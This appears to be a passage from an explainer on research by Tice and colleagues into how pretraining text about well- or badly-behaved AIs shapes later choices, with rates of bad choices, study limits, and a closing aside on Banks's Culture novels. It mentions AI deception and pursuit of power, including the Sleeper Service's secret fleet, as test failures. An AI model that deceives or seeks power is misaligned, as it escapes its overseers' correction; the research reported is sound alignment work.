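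After this stage, developers train a model to be helpful and safe before they release it, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later.

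The method also needs little extra training, because adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training works almost as well as including them throughout. Without the extra instruction, models that read the examples only at the end made the bad choice 15.2 per cent of the time after further training, compared with 13.2 per cent for models that read them throughout. The good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

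Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were too weak to be tested realistically on long tasks. The researchers could afford only one training run for each version, and they did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies rely on. Nobody yet knows whether the effect would appear in a frontier model.

The experiment shows that training a model on text about AIs can affect it, but not how much of the effect comes from fiction. The artificial documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news stories, lectures and textbook chapters. The filter removed technical writing about AI as well as stories about villainous AIs.

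The Culture novels would be an odd choice as examples of good AI behavior. The documents that worked often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and has reasons for rejecting it. Deception and the pursuit of power count as bad choices in the test questions, so a model that imitated the *Sleeper Service*, with its secret fleet, would do poorly. A developer would want stories about AIs that let people check and correct them. Banks thought we should let AIs be themselves, so he had little reason to write such stories.
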